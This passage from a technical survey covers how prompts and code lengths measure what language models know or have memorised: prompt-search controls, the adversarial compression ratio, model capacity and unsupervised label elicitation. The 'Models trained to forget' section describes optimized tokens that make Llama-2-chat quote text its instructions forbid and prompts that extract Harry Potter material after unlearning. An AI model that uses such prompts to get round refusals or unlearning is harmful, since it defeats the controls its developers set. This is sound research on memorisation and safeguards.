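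The relation between musicians and their genres shows the effect most clearly. The handwritten template got 0.8% of these facts right and AutoPrompt got 55.3%, but AutoPrompt's tokens ("freaking genre orchestra fiction acid") nearly always produce "jazz". Trained vectors in front of the untrained network also scored 55.3% by answering "jazz", so a score this high doesn't require hidden knowledge.

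Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones to see how much of the gains would remain. They called a fact easy if the naive Bayes classifier or either of two randomized BERTs could predict it after training on the same facts as the prompts, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
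| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates shrinks from 11 points to 2.4 on the hard facts. On hard facts about genre, it got 0.3% right, the same as the handwritten template. OptiPrompt keeps a lead of 8.7 points, and some of its correct answers on hard facts look like real recall. It placed the careers of the politicians Francis Hagerup and William Lyon Mackenzie King in Oslo and Ottawa, while AutoPrompt answered Copenhagen and Montreal. The search could also make answers worse. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, although a mined or paraphrased template had produced the right continent.

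The control shows that an optimized prompt's accuracy is no longer a lower bound on knowledge, but it doesn't provide a corrected bound. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 could understate what BERT knows, because BERT may well know many of the easy facts, and handwritten templates already bring out 41.5% of them. The difference could also overstate what BERT knows, because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, some hard facts may still be predictable from patterns their three models missed.

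*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) repeated the control on OPT-1.3b, which predicts the next token as current models do. Over three random initializations, AutoPrompt scored 0% in nearly all cases, and trained vectors at best retrieved the most common answer to each relation. The naive Bayes result doesn't depend on the model, so tuning prompts on these training facts gives the search the same patterns to learn for a model of any size.

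The jazz prompt can still have a positive net score after its own length is subtracted, because its five tokens take only about 75 bits to specify and favoring "jazz" can save more than that over a thousand musicians. Scoring false answers as well would reveal the problem, if the experimenter makes them by shuffling the true genres among the musicians. Jazz is then the false answer as often as the true one, so a prompt that favors jazz for everybody helps false answers as much as true ones on average. Shuffling doesn't catch rules that depend on the subject's name, like the one about football and FIFA.

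### How much a trained vector can carry

OptiPrompt learned more from the training facts than AutoPrompt did, and one likely reason is that vectors can hold far more information than tokens. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much a vector can hold by training one to make a model reproduce a given text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book almost perfectly, compared with 792 tokens of random words. Measured in bits, the vector saved about as much on random words as on books. The model can predict much of a book passage without the vector, so the same number of bits covers more tokens.

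For each model, one vector could save up to a roughly fixed number of bits. If a text's code length without the vector was below that limit, the model could use the vector to reproduce the text perfectly. If it was above, the vector cut the code length by about the limit. Even with the Pythia models, which had seen the books in training, vectors saved more bits on random words than on the books (1,108 against 793 for Pythia-1.4B).

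These figures allow a rough estimate of how much information OptiPrompt's vectors can hold. In the smallest Pythia model, one vector of 768 numbers, the same size as BERT's, saved about 500 bits on random words, and savings grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. If BERT behaves similarly, five vectors could carry around 2,500 bits for each relation, compared with 75 bits for five tokens. Those 2,500 bits would be enough to encode the most common answers and a long list of rules about names.

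Inspecting a trained vector also doesn't reveal what information it contains. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text from different random starting points and found them scattered about as widely as vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two working vectors produced errors. Someone who finds that a vector raises a model's accuracy therefore has to rely on controls to work out what information the vector supplies.

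### Prompts that nobody can read

Being able to read a prompt made of real tokens helps less than one might hope. Kervadec and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on LAMA relations with OPT-1.3b. Prompts written by people averaged 28.8%, AutoPrompt's tokens 46.1% and trained vectors 58.0%. The model assigned very low probability to AutoPrompt's tokens, with a perplexity of about 30,000, or roughly 15 bits per token. Specifying a token drawn at random from OPT's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits. The human prompts had a perplexity of about 400, or 8.6 bits per token.

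Kervadec and colleagues also found that the three kinds of prompt activated largely different units inside the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while units typical of trained vectors responded to punctuation and fragments of computer code. Kervadec and colleagues call it puzzling that units that respond to punctuation and code help produce correct facts.

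The earlier control helps explain their opening example. For the relation between places and continents, "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" does better than "[X] belongs to the continent of". The unreadable prompt contains the word "Antarctica", which is the right answer for 72% of the facts. This does not explain every gain. When Shin and colleagues tested another model, RoBERTa, on whether movie reviews are positive or negative, it scored 91.4% with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" added to each review, compared with 85.2% for "this movie was".

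*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) avoids the problem of skewed answers by not using facts. It starts with a readable prompt p*, collects text that the model writes after it, and searches for a different prompt p that makes the same text probable. The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = average over texts y written after p* of log2 [ P(y | p*) / P(y | p) ]

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the model's text when p replaces p*. The search often ended in gibberish that came closer to the original's effect than a readable reconstruction by GPT-4. Many of these "evil twins" also worked on other models, including commercial ones, so they don't depend entirely on accidents of one network. They show that a prompt can have much the same effect on a model as a readable one without making sense to a human reader. They don't reveal hidden knowledge,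 because the readable prompt already had the desired effect.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared readable prompts with their optimized counterparts layer by layer. In post-trained models, the two looked similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ from the start but also converged at the end.

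*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) used predictors of binary sequences small enough to test every possible prompt up to a given length. Many prompts were almost as good as the best one. When longer prompts were allowed, there were more of these near-ties, and the prompt that scored best on a sample of data was further from the true optimum. The wording of the best prompt found is therefore partly chance, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an explanation of the model, even if it is readable.

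### Many wordings instead of one

In 2024, *Evil twins are not that evil* described the use of machine-made prompts for extracting knowledge as "somewhat obsolete", because language models had become much better at responding to ordinary language. Prompting still gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, and newer work addresses this by asking about each fact in many natural ways. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many varied prompts for each fact and found that models hold more facts than even the best single template brings out. It also found that post-training models to follow instructions worsened their recall of facts.

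*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for example when given the source document up to the point where the answer appears. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including when the question is reversed. Facts that a model has encoded but doesn't know are a form of latent knowledge, and the paper concludes that recall is the bottleneck for factual accuracy.

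Prompt search exploits the weaker threshold. If any context is allowed, a string of tokens that makes BERT predict "jazz" would prove that BERT had encoded the genre of more than half the musicians in LAMA. A source document is a much better context because nobody has tuned it to produce the answers, although it may still narrow them down. An article about a New Orleans trumpeter makes "jazz" likely even for a model that has encoded nothing about him.

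### Limits on the search

A failed search also doesn't show, in general, that no good prompt exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt made of real tokens is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always succeeds. They measured success by the average code length of the answers, so the result covers the search for the highest prompt score. Deciding whether a sufficiently good prompt exists is NP-complete even for a single question with a single answer. The proof builds special networks that encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't imply that searches on real models usually fail.

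Yu and colleagues also proved limits that depend on length. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades along the answer and the average code length per token hardly changes. A short prompt can still save hundreds of bits in total if the text is long enough that the saving per token is small. If the prompt is vastly longer than the question, the model gives an answer almost the same probability for any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Such a prompt could score well on one question even though the question's content had almost no effect on the model's output.

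Their last result concerns the step from training examples to new ones. With probability 1 − δ, the share of questions on which a prompt succeeds differs between N training examples and the whole population by at most

[ √(8 L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)) ] / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T. Success here means getting the answer's code length below a chosen limit. The number of examples therefore has to be large relative to the length of the prompt. For five tokens from OPT's vocabulary of 50,265 and 1,000 examples, the guarantee at 95% confidence is that the two shares differ by no more than 70 percentage points, which is close to no guarantee. Bringing the margin down to 10 points would take about 49,000 examples.

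A better guarantee that a prompt generalizes would not answer the objection based on untrained models. A prompt that makes a model say "jazz" also works for new musicians, because most of them play jazz too. Testing on new facts shows that the prompt hasn't memorized particular answers, but it doesn't show whether the model knew them.

A language model can also do the searching. In the reverse-prompting game from *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, the player sees a text and writes a short prefix that makes it as probable as possible. The length limit keeps the player from copying out the text, so a large reduction in the text's bits has to draw on what the scoring model has learned. For example, GPT-2 XL needs 197 bits for the passage about unicorns in the Andes, and any five tokens from its vocabulary take about 78 bits to specify. If a five-token prefix reduced the passage's total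 by 120 bits, the reduction would be 42 bits more than the prefix itself could contain.

The paper proposes such games mainly as training. A model's probabilities determine which prefixes work, but the model may not be able to write a good one on request. Practice is supposed to close this gap between implicit and explicit knowledge. With a single text as the target, the game is close to the problem that Yu and colleagues proved NP-hard, so a player's best score is only a lower bound on how much a prefix of that length could save.

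## Memorised text and the shortest prompt that produces it

In the LAMA experiments it was hard to tell recall from a good guess, because an answer like "jazz" takes only a few bits to specify. A whole sentence is much harder to guess, and a short enough prompt can't contain all of it. With exact strings, researchers can also control how much there is to know by training models on text whose information content they chose.

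### The adversarial compression ratio

One common test for memorization gives a model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it writes the rest. In 2024, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, pointed out that a developer can defeat this test by telling the model not to quote. Accepting any prompt that works would go too far the other way, because the prompt could then contain the whole passage and an instruction to repeat it. Their proposal accepts any prompt that is shorter than the passage. If y is the target text and x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model write exactly y, the adversarial compression ratio is

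ACR = number of tokens in y / number of tokens in x*

The model always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each prompt has exactly one output. A training text counts as memorised if its ratio is above 1.

The line "To be or not to be, that is the question" has 12 tokens including its full stop, and a search found a four-token prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!", that produces it. The ratio of text length to prompt length is 12/4 = 3. For a less famous sentence of 26 tokens, the shortest prompt the search found had 45 tokens, a ratio of 0.58.

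Nobody can try every prompt, so the program starts with five random tokens and improves them with a gradient-guided search like AutoPrompt's. When it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and when it fails, with five more. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran it on Pythia-1.4B with four kinds of text:

| Text | Average ratio | Share with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 48% |
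| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| News sentences newer than the model | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

Larger models memorized more. The share of quotations that scored above 1 rose from 15% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to 56% for one with 12 billion.

The zero for random tokens is expected whatever the model has learned, because there are too few short prompts to produce most strings. Each prompt has only one output, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts shorter than n tokens can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the possible n-token strings. The news sentences are a more informative control, because English is predictable enough that a good enough search could in principle find short prompts for sentences the model has never seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no such case and concluded that their method resists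 false positives.

### Models trained to forget

A text's ratio can stay high after the model has stopped quoting it. Llama-2-7B-chat refuses to give a famous quotation when its instructions forbid doing so. Adding a few optimized tokens to the request still produced one, and this took about as many tokens with the ban as without it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this second training, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still made it produce a considerable share of them.

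Schwarzschild and colleagues' last case was a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. The share of Harry Potter material with a ratio above 1 was nearly as high as before that training. Correct answers also still took fewer bits than wrong ones, though more than before. Schwarzschild's group then optimized prompts to make the model answer affirmatively, without using any information about the correct answers. These prompts elicited 57% of the correct answers before the training and 50% after it. This is better evidence of latent knowledge than the ratio alone, because the search could not have put the answers into the prompts.

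### False positives and failed searches

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the search on a sentence that Llama 2 13B can't have memorized, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson said it in 2026, after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt that produces the 23-token sentence, a ratio of sentence length to prompt length of 1.05. The ratio for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", was 1.21.

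The prompt for Brunson's sentence contains "allowed", "worst", "think", "possible scenario" and other words from it, so the search had put part of the target into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues had also relaxed the criterion for success from exact output to an average probability of 0.9 per token, because in 11 of 16 runs the original program reported success with prompts that did not produce the text when the model generated output. Success by one token under a relaxed criterion is narrow, but it shows that a ratio just above 1 isn't enough to establish memorization. High ratios can mislead too, since, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note, "count from 1 to 1000" is a very short prompt for a very long text.

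A ratio below 1 proves even less, because a better search might find a shorter prompt. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided search with random trials, the results got slightly worse, but the pattern across the four kinds of text stayed the same. Cooper and colleagues say a model can have memorised a text that no prompt reliably produces, so they don't count failure to extract it as evidence for or against memorisation.

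### Tokens and bits

Schwarzschild and colleagues count tokens because a ratio of token counts is easier to explain to courts and regulators than a comparison of code lengths. But a token chosen freely from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits to specify, while the unicorn passage took only 4.3 bits per token with GPT-2 XL. At these rates, the prompt for Brunson's sentence takes 330 bits and the sentence about 100. The prompt therefore has enough bits to specify the sentence three times, and its net score would be around −230 bits.

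Counting bits would also reject many texts that the model has memorised. At the same rates, a freely chosen prompt saves as many bits as it takes to encode only when the text has at least about 3.5 times as many tokens as the prompt, which rules out even the line from *Hamlet*. A well-memorised text also takes few bits to encode, with or without a prompt. After "To be or not", the next words are almost certain, so no prompt can save many bits on them. This kind of memorisation can be detected from the code length itself, which is lower than for comparable text outside the model's training data.

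Cooper and colleagues made that comparison for whole books with Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability of the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. As a control, they used a book by the same author published after the model's training, with quotations of older works removed. They took the probability of the control's most probable passage as the threshold.

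For *The Da Vinci Code* the threshold was a probability of about 10^−21, or 70 bits, and passages more probable than that covered 68.5% of the book. Passages likely to appear within 100,000 sampling attempts covered only 12.3%, and a passage right at the threshold would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. In this case, code lengths reveal knowledge that a model's output would almost never show. The control makes it unlikely that the text was simply predictable, although that control is one newer book that only approximately matches the older one. The method found little memorization in another novel, *Killer Instinct*, where only one passage exceeded that book's threshold.

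### Prompting complexity

Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, excludes unreadable prompts from the start. The prompting complexity of a text t for a model f is

Ψ_f(t) = length of the shortest plausible prompt p for which f(p) = t

where a plausible prompt is one that a person could read and might have written. The model is one that follows instructions, and it decodes deterministically. A softer version accepts any output within a set distance of t. Cosma illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob, who each type rough notes and have the same model expand them into a polished email. Since they share the model, the notes contain nearly everything one has to tell the other, and prompting complexity asks how short such notes can be.

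The definition is modeled on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print a given string. That length depends on the computer too, but only within limits. As *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) explains, for any two universal computers there is a constant c such that

|K1(s) − K2(s)| ≤ c for every string s

because the first can run a program that simulates the second, and c is the length of that program. Language models can't do this for one another. No prompt turns GPT-2 into Llama 3, so no constant limits how far their prompting complexities can differ. A text that takes five words with one model may be out of reach for another, and a new tokenizer or a different decoding rule can also change the value. Prompting complexity therefore describes a text and a model together and has no value for the text alone.

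The shortest prompt is computable in principle, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window. In practice, GPT-2's vocabulary already gives 6 × 10^18 strings of four tokens, and checking which of them are plausible would be a separate task. Pass avoids the search by treating the random digits that select the model's tokens as the program, and so uses code length instead of prompt length.

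If a model copies perfectly, the prompting complexity of a text is at most the length of the text plus the length of a short instruction to repeat it. Real models copy less reliably. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 50-token passages from Wikipedia, and it reproduced 70.1% of those in its training data and 70.6% of newer ones. These near-equal rates show that success with a copying prompt is not evidence that a model memorized the text.

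A single prompt can determine only a limited amount of text. In the online discussion *Hutter-Prize for Prompts*, one participant estimated that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 would need about 16 million bits to encode a 100-megabyte excerpt of Wikipedia. A prompt that fills a 2,048-token window can convey only about 32,000 bits, so the participant was confident that no single prompt would produce the excerpt.

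### Random strings with a known number of bits

A model can also produce a training text because it has learned something more general. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100, which a model that can do arithmetic could work out. They therefore trained models on strings with no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training a model with GPT-2's design from scratch on N strings, they computed

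stored bits = 704 × N − total code length of the N strings under the trained model

The strings are independent of each other, so any bits saved on one must come from information about that string that the model stored during training. As the number of strings grew, the total rose and then leveled off, and its maximum is the estimate of the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, the full content of about 35,700 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The overall estimate was 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower limits, since training may not find the parameters that store the most.

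A model can save bits on patterned text by learning the pattern as well as by memorising the text. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) separates the two using artificial strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. A string takes 35.44 bits if every token is equally likely, and 20.93 bits for an ideal model that knows the rules behind the strings but not which ones appeared in training. If a string from the training data takes fewer than 20.93 bits, the model must have stored something about that particular string.

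Nobody knows the corresponding baseline for English, so Morris and colleagues used a model trained on much more text as the reference and counted only the bits the smaller model saved beyond it. When the training set was very large and free of duplicates, models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues attribute all of the successful completions to generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages may have had near copies in the training data, and that the failure of one extraction method does not show that others would fail. One of Morris and colleagues' own findings fits the second objection. In some cases, code lengths separated training passages from unseen ones with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, although the model could not complete any of the passages.

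### Facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Apart from the name, each person's facts contain 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible combinations. They used sentence templates to turn the facts into short biographies and trained models on them.

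To find out what a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li added up code lengths only over the names and the facts. A phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" contains nothing specific to a person, so they left it out. For N people whose names come from 160 million possible ones, the formula is

stored bits = N × (log2 160,000,000 − average code length of a name) + N × (47.6 − average code length of a person's facts)

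Even a perfect model needs log2 N bits to pick out one of N names. With a million people it would therefore store 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits of facts per person, or about 55 million bits in all.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored a little over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. About 31 million parameters were enough to learn the facts about a million people almost perfectly. With 100 appearances per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of every useful passage, it fell only by a factor of 2.

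Training length probably explains part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so a model learning 36,000 strings was trained on each one more than 50,000 times. The two figures also measure different things. Every token in a random string adds to the total, but the total for a model trained on biographies excludes the wording around the facts, even though storing that wording uses parameters.

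### Adapters on a frozen model

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-string method to LoRA adapters, small sets of additional parameters that developers train while the model's own parameters stay fixed. It used the same 704-bit strings and the same subtraction, but counted a string as zero if its code length was still above 704 bits. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was trained on ordinary text, initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string, so an adapter had to shorten that code by 364 bits before the measure registered any storage.

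On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when Tan and colleagues trained the whole model. Strings left out of training gained less than 0.25 bits each, so the savings were specific to the training strings. The number of bits stored per parameter depended on where the adapters were placed and how long they were trained. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information across positions. The figures after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000.

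Trained vectors placed in front of the text did far worse, at 0.19 bits per parameter, or about 36 bits per vector. Kuratov and colleagues' vectors held hundreds or thousands of bits, but each was trained to reproduce only one text. OptiPrompt's vectors had to work for many facts at once, so they may well hold less than the 2,500 bits per relation estimated earlier.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised training on the correct answers and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. At the same accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its examples with supervised training as with reinforcement learning. When they planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training set, the adapter stored 92% of the secret bits with supervised training and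 none with reinforcement learning, because the model rarely produced a secret that could earn a reward.

### Storing a text and using it

The random-string experiments show that code lengths can measure stored information, because a model could only have learned those strings in training. They can't test whether a model can use what it has stored, since a random string has no content to use.

The invented biographies do have content. In one version of the data, each person's biography never changed, and in another the templates and their order varied. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li report from earlier work that facts learned from a single fixed wording are almost impossible to extract for other tasks. A model can reproduce such a biography word for word and still be unable to answer "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", even after fine-tuning on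 questions of this kind. Models trained on varied biographies could answer such questions after fine-tuning.

The stored-bits formula gives similar results for both models because it uses the code length of the birth date in its training context. In a fixed biography, the same words always come before the date, so the model may have linked the date to those words instead of to the person. Measuring the date's code length after a newly worded question would better test whether the model can use the fact.

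A model can also know what a text is about without having memorized it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically no passages from *Killer Instinct*, but it could still have learned the plot from reviews and summaries. A test that looks for exact strings would miss that knowledge.

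## Choosing prompts and labels without an answer key

Every measurement so far needed a target text chosen in advance, such as the name of a capital city or a passage from a book. When nobody can answer the questions reliably, researchers have no correct answer to use as the target. They can still measure how a model's probabilities relate to one another, and they have used such measures to choose prompts and even to produce the missing answers.

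### Mutual information between questions and answers

AutoPrompt needed up to 1,000 labeled facts per relation. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose among prompts using only unlabeled questions. They start with templates, which are wordings with a gap for the question. For each template t and question x, they record the probabilities of the possible answers y, rescaled to sum to one. The template's score is

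I(t) = H( average of P(y | x, t) over all x ) − average over all x of H( P(y | x, t) )

where H is the entropy of a distribution. The first term is high when the answers are spread evenly over the options across all questions, and the second is low when the model is confident about each one. The difference is the mutual information between the questions and the model's answers. It equals the average number of bits by which a question makes the model's own answer more probable than that answer is across all questions.

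Suppose half of a set of movie reviews are positive and half negative, and the model has to call each film "good" or "bad". With invented numbers, four templates might compare as follows:

| Template | P("good"), positive reviews | P("good"), negative reviews | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 100% |
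| Always unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Always "good" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0% |

The reversed template might ask what someone who disagreed with the review would call the film. The answers are confident, varied and always wrong, yet the template scores as high as the useful one. A template could also score 0.53 bits by leading the model to call films with long reviews "good" and films with short reviews "bad". Its accuracy would be 50% if review length were unrelated to the verdict.

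The method therefore depends on assumptions outside the formula. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 sensible templates for each dataset and checked a few outputs by eye, which should exclude templates worded for the wrong task. They also argue that GPT-3 is probably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. If so, a template that produces confident answers should also produce more correct ones.

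They tested eight models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 500 examples from each of eight datasets. The tasks included reading comprehension, filling in missing words and classifying movie reviews. With the largest model, the chosen template beat the average template on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one.

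For that model, the correlation between score and accuracy ranged from 0.92 on SQuAD, a reading test, to 0.33 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No template got more than 54% on WiC, where guessing gets 50%, so the templates differed little in accuracy. Smaller models did worse on two-option tasks, and the correlation was sometimes negative. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy.

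Choosing one of 20 templates takes only 4.3 bits, and this choice used no correct answers. The search can't have put the answers into the template, the way AutoPrompt's search did with its "jazz" prompt, so the extra accuracy is good evidence of an ability the model already had.

### Prompts the model finds predictable

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, choose prompts without using any answers. They measure each prompt's perplexity with a question filled in, average it over 1,000 questions, and pick the prompt with the lowest average. They reason that a model can make better use of wordings that resemble its training text.

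One task was to sort news stories by topic. OPT-175B, a model from Meta, got 40.9% right with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across 108 wordings, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. Choosing prompts with low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, another large model. On movie reviews, however, OPT-175B gave the right label a higher probability after the less predictable prompts.

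This criterion minimizes only one part of the net score, the bits needed to encode the prompt, and ignores the bits the prompt saves. It can work only among sensible wordings, and Gonen and colleagues limit their claim to those. AutoPrompt's strings, which fall outside that limit, beat human prompts even though they were far less predictable to the model.

In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared several such criteria on 13 datasets, using 100 prompts per dataset and ten models. Prompts chosen by perplexity did no better than the average prompt. This may be because the question could appear anywhere in their prompts, while Gonen and colleagues always put it first in classification tasks. Most of the other criteria approximate parts of the mutual information formula.

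The best existing criterion favored prompts that split the model's top answers evenly among the categories. Prompts chosen this way achieved 87.8% of the best prompt's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives each answer category equal weight. Yang and colleagues raised this to 95.0% by also favoring, for each question, the prompt that gave the most confident answer. These percentages are not comparable with Sorensen and colleagues' 90%, which measures how much of the gap between the average and best prompts was closed. If the average prompt scores 50 and the best scores 70, a prompt that scores 60 closes half the gap but has 86% of the best score.

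Yang and colleagues also divided each answer's probability by its average over all questions, so that an answer the model favors everywhere loses its advantage. This improved the results further, but it doesn't solve the reversed-template problem. Preferring an even split can also select a poor prompt when the true answers are unevenly distributed, and preferring confidence can favor a prompt that produces the same answer every time. The comparison left out datasets where always giving the most common answer would do well, and those where every prompt did worse than chance.

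Accuracy is harder to predict across different tasks, because some questions are more difficult than others however one words them. In *FAMICOM*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) paired questions from 28 tasks with worked examples from other tasks. The model's familiarity with the prompt, as they measured it, correlated with accuracy at 0.43. Dividing familiarity by the model's own estimate of how many steps the question takes raised the correlation to 0.85. The benefit was smaller when they chose between wordings for the same task. On five datasets, choosing wordings by their measure improved accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over the original instructions, compared with 3.3 for choosing by perplexity.

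### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a base model to produce the answer key itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searches for the true/false labels that best predict one another. If D is the set of claims x1, …, xn with labels y1, …, yn, the score is

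U(D) = α × [ sum over i of log P(yi | xi, all other claims and their labels) ] − number of contradictions

The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute each term, a program puts the other labeled claims into the prompt as worked examples and reads the model's probability for the remaining claim's label. The constant α, initially 50, sets how heavily this sum counts relative to the contradictions.

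Mutual predictability resembles a negative code length, but the program predicts each label with all the others already known, so the score doesn't measure the code length of the whole answer key. If two labels always match, encoding both takes one bit, but encoding either one takes no bits once the other is known. Giving every claim the same label therefore scores very well. The count of contradictions is meant to prevent this, using simple rules: two different answers to a math problem can't both be true, nor can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

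Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. Requiring exactly one true claim in each pair leaves four of the 16 possible labelings. Two of these are mixed, for example with honesty and cheating on tests both labeled more harmless, so their labels predict each other badly. The other two are the correct labeling and its opposite, in which lying and cheating are more harmless. The score favors the correct one only because the model has already learned a notion of what "harmless" means.

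Trying every labeling is impossible for thousands of claims, so ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape a dead end:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labeled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
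4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T goes down during the search, so that it accepts fewer and fewer bad changes.
5. It repeats this until it has labeled the whole set.

The experimenter then fine-tunes the model on these labels or uses them as worked examples in a prompt.

### Results against human and gold labels

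Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on three tasks. Two were to judge solutions to GSM8K problems and answers to TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. The third was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user request from the Alpaca dataset. Reward models, which grade a chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning, make this kind of judgment. The table gives accuracy on test questions after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. Gold labels are the benchmark's own correct answers.

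| Training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model simply asked) | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Gold | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One human annotator per example | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on the third. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and gold labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators reached about 60%. The base models had done little better than chance when asked directly, so task accuracy had missed much of what they could judge. Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's training data included some of the benchmark questions.

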